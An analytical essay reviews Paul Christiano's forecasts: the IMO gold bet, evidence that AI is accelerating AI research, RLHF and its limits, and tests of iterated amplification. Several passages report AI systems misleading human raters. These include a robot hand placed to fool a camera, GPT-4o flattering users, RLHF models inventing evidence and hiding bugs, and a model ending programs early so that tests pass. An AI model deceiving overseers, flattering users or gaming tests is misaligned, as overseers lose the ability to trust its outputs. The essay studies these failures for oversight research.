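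### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, but they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to prove the answers to six hard problems. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have this ability by the end of 2025. Christiano thought bronze or silver more likely, at perhaps 20%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

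In early 2022, Christiano published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and said how he would react to losing. He might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the steady growth of machine learning does. He might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and he would conclude that his forecasts had been too confident.

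Christiano lost the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and three former medallists graded its proofs for OpenAI. Google reported a gold-medal result within days. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed it.

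OpenAI's model missed problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule, so it did not achieve the result he had given a 4% chance. He had written that winning gold without solving the hardest problems would shift his views in the same direction as solving them, but somewhat less.

Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano did, so the result favours him as a forecaster by two to one. Christiano accepted that people might reasonably shift their trust by less, because neither man had studied the question carefully. The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Raising the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% makes sense only if an AI gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow one.

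That seems too much, given the limits Christiano himself saw in the bet. He wrote that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He also wrote that it would reveal little about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, or about how heavily people would invest in economically important areas before takeoff.

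The way AI won gold also looks fairly gradual. AI had reached the silver standard a year earlier, so a slightly worse version came first, as Christiano's theory predicts. Soon after he posted the terms, traders on the prediction market put the chance of gold at 40–58%, so the result was much further from his forecast than from theirs. Wei credited general-purpose training and longer thinking rather than methods built for the Olympiad, which is closer to the steady growth of machine learning than to the special engineering effort Christiano had in mind. However, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the result surprised many of his colleagues, who knew the recent trend especially well.

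### The feedback from AI to AI research

Yudkowsky's fast takeoff depends on AI becoming able to improve itself and then outpacing everything else. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at AI research to come before AI that is excellent at it, so that the feedback builds up gradually. There was little data to test this until 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, reports that the share of the company's AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Because "leads" is a threshold, gradual improvement could produce such an abrupt rise. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Success rates at OpenAI rose more evenly. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that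 would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

Progress on this kind of everyday work may be slower than the benchmarks imply. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He attributes the difference to the benchmarks' use of neat tasks with clear answers. Slower growth on real work would make an abrupt takeoff less likely in the near term, but it would not show that later growth will be smooth.

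The most direct evidence comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%. Human researchers still direct the work.

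This is a larger effect than Anthropic had publicly acknowledged. In August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

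Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July.

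But the best score from any company kept rising at 14 points a year. Anthropic was about three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and slightly ahead by June, so part of its acceleration in the public data comes from catching up. METR's estimate also includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule that out.

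Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the true gain were much smaller, it would be hard to explain why research is going only twice as fast unless something else were holding it back. On Christiano's picture, we would expect AI to speed up parts of the work greatly in the early stages but the whole only modestly. However, METR saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop further acceleration, and the gap between the partial and overall gains could close quickly if AI took over the remaining parts.

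The feedback has been gradual so far, but this is only limited evidence about takeoff. The record up to 2026 is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the jump to come when AI no longer needs human researchers, and it still needs them. The next few years could provide much stronger evidence. Christiano's view would be supported if AI speeds up research by a factor of three, then five, then ten, with a slightly better model behind each increase, and refuted if one model takes the factor from two to fifty. Companies may also keep their best models private for longer, so progress that is continuous inside a laboratory could still reach everyone else as a jump.

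## What did the adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback confirm?

Developers now train almost every widely used language model partly on people's judgements of its output, so Christiano was right that this kind of training would be practical. He recalled in January 2023 that most of the machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 doubted that anyone could train AI on something as expensive as human evaluation. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive.

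The success of RLHF shows that people can teach a model what they want if they can recognize a good answer. It reveals much less about supervising work that people can't judge, and several results since 2020 suggest that RLHF alone does badly on such work.

### How the training works

RLHF avoids most of the human work of judging outputs because people judge only a small sample and the reward model scores the rest. People usually compare outputs instead of scoring each one because their comparisons are more consistent, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found.

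The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. A standard formula for pairwise contests, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the choice the person made. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss.

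Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training adjusts the scores more. For instance, lowering A to 0.9 and raising B to 0.7 would give B a 45% chance and reduce the loss to 0.80.

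Training then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. To stop it from drifting too far from the model it started as, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

R = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

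If this training worked perfectly, it would multiply the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescale the results to add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give answers A and B, with their original scores, the trained model would give A about 7 times as often as B when β is 0.4, and about 3,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Yet the reward model estimated only a 69% chance that a person would prefer A. With a weak penalty, the trained model therefore almost always gives the answer that the reward model scores slightly higher, even when that ranking is wrong.

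In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model with no penalty, rewarding it for text that an automatic classifier, standing in for people, rated as cheerful. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues began with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. On eight robotics tasks, 700 such choices trained systems nearly as well as the tasks' real scoring rules did. Nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices collected in less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, counted this as 900 bits of feedback, about as much information as a short sentence.

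In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing, so the researchers concluded that reducing the feedback further would save little. But one system never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, perhaps because the clips people had to judge were too short and confusing.

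Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). Using 5,000 human choices, they trained the model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

Their attempt at summarisation went less well, even with 60,000 choices to learn from. The model learned what the raters rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted. It mostly copied whole sentences from the text, and the hired raters preferred the results to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that raters were checking mainly for copying, since that is a quick way to confirm a summary is accurate.

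A coding error in the same project reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to write fluent English that earned the lowest possible scores. Raters had been instructed to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarisation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and supervised the raters much more closely. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 65,000 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human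 summaries.

The last step was to extend the method from one task to whatever customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

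People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although the training data contained few examples of either. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, with conversations added to the data, and released it in November 2022.

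These results strongly support the third claim. Between 2019 and 2022, the largest model that OpenAI trained in this way grew more than 200-fold, while the number of prompts that people judged fell from 60,000 to 33,000 (though ranking responses takes longer than choosing one). If larger models had needed proportionally more feedback, the method would soon have become too expensive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the main way of preparing language models for release, and named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as examples.

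Reinforcement learning from human feedback succeeded partly because language models were first trained on large amounts of text, which the forecast did not include. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned what a polite answer or a good summary looks like, so feedback only has to show which kind of text people want. Christiano and a colleague built a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of language model, but it seemed too weak to be worth scaling up. Human judgement became an efficient way to train language models once they had learned most of what they needed from text.

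### A first step that took longer than planned

Christiano regarded RLHF as groundwork for amplification and debate, which nobody could try on real questions until RLHF worked. In 2017 he hoped to have RLHF running on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by about the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of two and a half. Counted from mid-2017, that factor puts the prototype in early 2021, when he left OpenAI. By then his team had begun to try simple tasks in which people relied on AI for the subtasks, such as summarising a book in pieces.

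He also underestimated how capable the models would need to be. In the discussion that followed his account, he said he had expected debate and splitting up tasks to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. Curie was about a hundred times too small. He was right that the first step was feasible but wrong about when it would happen, and his forecasts for the later steps were further off.

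### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that RLHF had done serious harm. He thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive things, and he thought RLHF was much better than imitation at preventing this. He also doubted that others would have developed it as soon, since apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, no company focused on making AI more capable had built its own version.

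Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, released when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He believed that a model trained to imitate well-written conversations would have had nearly the same effect, and that the later release of GPT-4 would have made people notice anyway. He also thought that OpenAI's other researchers would have developed RLHF or something equally good once it mattered commercially, and that developing it early gave safety researchers a head start on harder problems.

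Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much RLHF added to imitation. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an equally large model trained only on the contractors' written answers about 73% of the time. That is a bigger improvement than Christiano's argument suggests. However, InstructGPT had learned from the 33,000 rankings as well as the written answers, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford a comparison with an equal amount of human writing, so nobody in the dispute had a fair test to cite.

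Average preferences also provide little evidence about Habryka's main concern, which was how often a chatbot embarrasses its owner. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023, as an example of what companies get without RLHF. But the example relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and a third commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

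Christiano's and Habryka's views ended up closer than they had started. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with a total of $200–500 billion, because an increase of 2–5% seemed plausible to him. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka was at least as worried about the release drawing more companies into the race, which would make regulation harder, as he was about the speedup.

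Another of Christiano's arguments connects RLHF to his views on takeoff. He thought that if safety researchers kept AI from becoming useful, people would be slower to notice what it could do and would then rush to spend more once they did, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush, which is true but would be hard for competing companies to do.

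The estimates of weeks gained or lost are guesses, and the dispute hardly affects the third claim. Habryka's case is strongest if RLHF worked very well. If Christiano is right that imitation would have worked nearly as well for ChatGPT, RLHF was practical but less important to the first successful chatbots than is commonly believed.

### Pushing the reward model too far

A reward model only approximates the preferences of the people it learned from, and training pushes a model toward answers that exploit the difference. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of summarisers against one reward model, each optimised more strongly than the last. At first the summaries improved. Then people liked them less while the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries that people liked least.

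Some of the errors were easy to identify. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training a model against that reward model therefore favored wordier summaries.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports how the damage grows. The researchers used one "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could compare the true score with the score from an imperfect copy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score follows

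R = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(a/b). So by the time a model has moved 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point, it is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse.

The penalty for drifting did not solve the problem. Among models that had drifted equally far from their starting point, it raised the imperfect score but made no measurable difference to the true one. Larger language models did better overall, but the gap between the two scores grew much as it did for smaller ones.

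Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation either. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes their results well, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and drift, but over-optimisation continued and may have worsened. How far developers can safely optimise a model also depends on how many comparisons they have collected, and researchers were still trying to determine that relationship in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

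In practice, developers can stop early and ask people to judge fresh outputs, which reveals the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had already found that when they collected all the feedback for the game Pong at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. Collecting feedback throughout training prevented this. However, such feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong with the new outputs.

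### When people prefer the wrong answer

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix, such as tired or careless raters, and those that would require a different method. The second group includes tasks that people judge badly even when they try, and models that learn to mislead their raters. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, raters looking for flaws in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

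In another example, a robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, so the system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which made the hand appear to be grasping it. Training reinforced this behavior because the raters approved of it, even though nobody had designed the robot to deceive them.

Flattery is the best-known example in language models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon reported that it praised bad ideas and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic tests and trials with users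 looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

People could correct this failure of judgement, since users could recognise flattery once they thought about it and OpenAI could remove the faulty signal. Casper and colleagues also caution that models flatter people to some extent before RLHF, and that it is unclear how much the training adds. The episode shows that the kind of judgement matters as well as the amount, because millions of quick ratings produced a worse model than a smaller number of careful ones had.

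In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and several co-authors used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

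The time limit matters, since people with a whole day might have caught most of these errors, but it also reasonably simulates an overseer who can't follow everything the system does. The models in this study were far from superhuman, and the raters could have worked out the right answers with enough effort. Ordinary RLHF still taught the models to exploit what the raters had no time to check. This is good evidence that the success of the third claim doesn't carry over to tasks beyond human judgement, and that more ratings of the same kind would not help.

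### AI feedback and automatic checks

Developers have since reduced their reliance on human raters in two ways. Both affect the problem of evaluating superhuman work, though neither was mainly a response to it.

One is to let an AI system make the comparisons. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it in two stages:

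1. The model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers in the light of a principle and rewrites them. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human choices about which answers are more helpful, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

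People still decide what the model should value, but they do so by writing a page of rules instead of labelling tens of thousands of harmful answers. That made feedback much cheaper. It also resembles the 2018 plans in that AI does part of the overseer's work. But a person can usually tell whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, so the AI judge saved labour on a task people could already do and did not test whether AI can help people judge what they otherwise couldn't.

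The other way is to use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing a model's answer to a mathematical problem with the known answer or running tests on a program it wrote. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no human ratings, rewarding it for correct answers and for using the right format. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it expected the model to exploit their errors during a long training run.

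Verifiable rewards, like the rules of Go, can train a model to solve problems that no human rater could solve, but only where somebody can write a test for correct solutions. They made human oversight less necessary for much of mathematics and programming, where AI has since advanced fastest.

Automatic checks can also mislead. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make programming tests pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. Tests, too, only approximate what people want. Flattery can't sway them as it can a human rater, but a human might notice a suspicious solution that passes the tests.

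Developers now combine these signals. DeepSeek trained the finished version of R1 with automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, was trained with automatic checks where they were available and otherwise judged its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot kept training this judgement on tasks with checkable answers, hoping it would also improve on the others. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said that its model Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers. The companies with the most capable models reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they rely on each signal.

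Human preferences therefore remain part of training, mostly for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that people can judge. A design for a city's transport system, the example from 2018, is still hard to evaluate with any of these methods. No program can score it, a rater with ten minutes can't see its flaws, and an AI judge that learned from such raters may miss the same flaws.

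## Was iterated amplification ever carried out?

Nobody appears to have published a complete run of iterated amplification in which people split up real questions. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, and some training methods now in use resemble it. The evidence for the fourth claim, that people can get better answers by splitting hard judgements into easier ones, is good for tasks that divide cleanly but weak for the tasks Christiano most wanted to handle.

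### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model received a table showing how a shuffle rearranges 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. In another, it had to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

These questions can be split into simpler ones. To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, you can ask where it goes after 20, and then where an item in that position goes after another 20. Each of those questions can be split again, until each one is about a single shuffle and can be answered from the table. The model did not receive the correct answers to the questions about many shuffles.

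Amplification did almost as well as ordinary training on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and recombining, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. People could realistically supply only the smaller number of examples.

In OpenAI's 2018 experiment, a hand-written program took the person's place throughout. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* explained that using an actual person would have introduced complications, and that OpenAI planned to do so later. The experiment did show that a model can learn from a changing target built out of its own answers without training becoming unstable, as some had feared it would.

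Even in these clean conditions, the model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also slightly less accurate on long questions than the model was on the shorter ones they split into, because the team needed several of the shorter answers to be correct.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied the human part. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a large problem by dividing the thinking among many people who each see little of the whole. Ought (2018) built a web app called Mosaic, in which participants answered a question by passing subquestions to others, and another called Relay, which let them divide the work however they liked. One participant in a relay on mathematical problems recalled that writing a fast test for prime numbers could be done in ten minutes without understanding the full problem.

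In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to split up tasks and instead asked them to split up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task required an enormous tree of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already write good answers, there is little point in reproducing their skill through tiny steps. And a judgement about which of two answers is better can serve directly as a training signal.

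In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge, under the same restrictions, decided which answer to believe.

The trees grew out of control here as well. One ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method worked reliably.

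This is weaker evidence against amplification than it looks, because Ought's participants had to work through every subquestion by hand, whereas in amplification a trained model would have learned to answer most of them directly. It is more worrying that people struggled to find good ways to split questions. Many of their strategies worked only for that game, and Ought decided that its own staff would have to design better ones. Amplification relies on people for this skill, at least until a model has learned it from them.

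Ought (2020) then ran a much smaller experiment. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Out of 49 arguments, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the results, and two other settings it reported gave 59% and 55%. Arguments with subclaims did little better than arguments with quotations alone (69% against 65%), and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. This comparison is important because amplification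 works only if deeper splitting keeps helping.

The mistakes show what is lost when an argument is split into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their real age were spread across the review, and no short quotation contained enough of them. In other cases, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, which is hard to see when reading only one step.

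Owain Evans, one of the researchers, shared the results on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai commented that he found them inconclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned, since he could find nothing more recent. Ought had moved on to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers.

The change was partly planned. Ought had used people only because language models could not yet do open-ended reasoning, and it had always intended to automate their work. In 2019, its system based on GPT-2 answered about 30% of a set of multi-step factual questions. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, its predictions matched the steps people used to split the problem only 15% of the time. GPT-3 was better suited to this, and EleutherAI, a research group, split arithmetic tasks into smaller ones so that it could complete tasks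 it otherwise failed. Elicit could then split a question such as whether a study was double-blind into smaller ones about placebos and what the participants knew, down to questions about what a single paragraph stated. This work is useful, but a careful person could do all of these tasks unaided, so they don't test whether splitting questions extends what people can judge.

### Summaries of summaries

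*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the large test with human feedback that came closest to iterated amplification. Christiano helped manage the team at OpenAI. The researchers wanted to train a model to summarise whole novels without paying people to read them, since reading one took over 12 hours on average.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People trained the model at each level by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged a summary only against the text the model was given, which was usually a set of the model's own shorter summaries. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

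To test the model's summaries, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and more than 15% scored five, a score some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

The summaries often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning a dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he became president. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that a main theme of a book, such as growing resentment between two characters, may consist of details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

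Errors accumulated from the lower levels to the top, and whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level. The training signal also got worse, because raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from made little sense. Training on the upper levels did not improve the results, and one later model with more of this training was noticeably worse, which the researchers could not explain.

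Much of the damage came from summarising each passage without knowing what the summary was for. In a small side test, the researchers included a question about the book in every step. The final text then contained the correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Amplification also tailors its subquestions to the original question, so results from a fixed division of the text probably understate what the full method could do.

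Two other parts of amplification were missing. A program decided how to divide the work, and the researchers skipped distillation, which would have meant training a model to summarise a book in one step. Outperforming a single copy of the model was also very easy, because GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. By 2024, several models could read a whole novel at once, which removed the main reason to split a book for ordinary summaries.

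### Is modern training amplification under another name?

People sometimes say that AI companies now practise amplification without calling it that. Three current methods partly resemble it. The table shows, for each of them and for the original, who judges the work, whether a trusted overseer could check each step, and what keeps errors from building up.

| Method | Who judges | Could an overseer check each step? | What limits errors |
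|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person assisted by copies of the model | Yes, if the person can split the question well | The person's choice of subquestions and way of combining answers |
| Reasoning models trained on their own longer reasoning | Usually an automatic check of the final answer | Sometimes, but training rarely depends on it | The accuracy of the automatic check |
| Agents that hand subtasks to copies | A lead agent, then tests or a user | Often, but there may be too many steps to read | Tests, and review by the lead agent |
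| Models trained on AI-written judgements | A model applying principles that people wrote | Often, though the judge usually sees a whole answer | Human spot checks and revisions to the principles |

The second question is close to a distinction that Ought (2022) drew in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Suppose a company wants an AI adviser on product launches. It could train the system on which past decisions made money, or train it to make decisions that a supervisor, using AI tools to examine the reasoning, finds sensible in advance. Amplification belongs with the second approach. But as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the finished model may still reach its answers by a completely different route from the one people used to build its training data.

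Reasoning models improve in a way that resembles the cycle of amplification and distillation. A long written attempt usually beats a quick answer, and training on the results of long attempts helps the next version find good answers more easily. The long attempt replaces the team of copies, and the training replaces distillation.

A verifiable reward usually determines which attempts were good. Christiano and colleagues had already compared amplification with a method of this kind, AlphaZero, which mastered Go by learning from its own search. They wrote that the key difference was that amplification has no outside score. By their standard, most reasoning models are closer to AlphaZero, so we can learn little from their success about the tasks for which Christiano proposed amplification, where no such score exists.

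Some experiments do without the outside score. In *TTRL* (2025), Yuxin Zuo and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts, which roughly tripled one model's score on contest mathematics problems. A group of copies did better than a single copy and could teach it, which is the central idea of amplification. But no person took part, and Rulin Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even random rewards substantially improved the mathematics scores of the same family of models, so some of the gain may have come from bringing out skills the model already had.

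**Agents that delegate** look most like the 2018 diagrams. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab let a model search a very long text with code, pick out parts and send questions about them to copies of itself. The method handled texts up to about a hundred times longer than the model could read at once. It also avoids one weakness of the book summaries, because the model decides how to split the text based on the question and can return to the original.

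Whether a team does better than one agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared teams and single agents with matched tools and computing budgets. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, which divides into separate enquiries. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Copies can work on such tasks one after another, as Christiano and colleagues had hoped, but handing over the work took effort and lost information that a single agent would have kept.

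These systems have amplification's structure, but they also lack the overseer it was meant to have. Human judgement was supposed to define the goal, but it is mostly absent from the individual steps. The lead agent decides how to split the job and whether to accept the parts, and people generally see only the finished product. A person could read the messages between agents, but that becomes impractical when there are thousands.

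**Training on AI-written judgements**, as in Constitutional AI, includes a small amount of amplification, because the model trains on its own rewritten answers, which are usually better than its first attempts. But one model normally judges each answer as a whole, and nobody splits the question into smaller ones for it. Any blind spot in that model affects all its labels, so collecting more labels does not help.

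Detailed marking schemes come closer to what Ought attempted. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. A model checks one criterion at a time, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care, and its judgements matched those of physicians about as well as physicians' judgements matched one another. This is probably the best evidence that people can split a difficult judgement into parts that AI can use. But the physicians could have judged the answers themselves, so the result shows that splitting saves expert time, not whether it can help people judge answers that experts don't understand.

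### How errors compound

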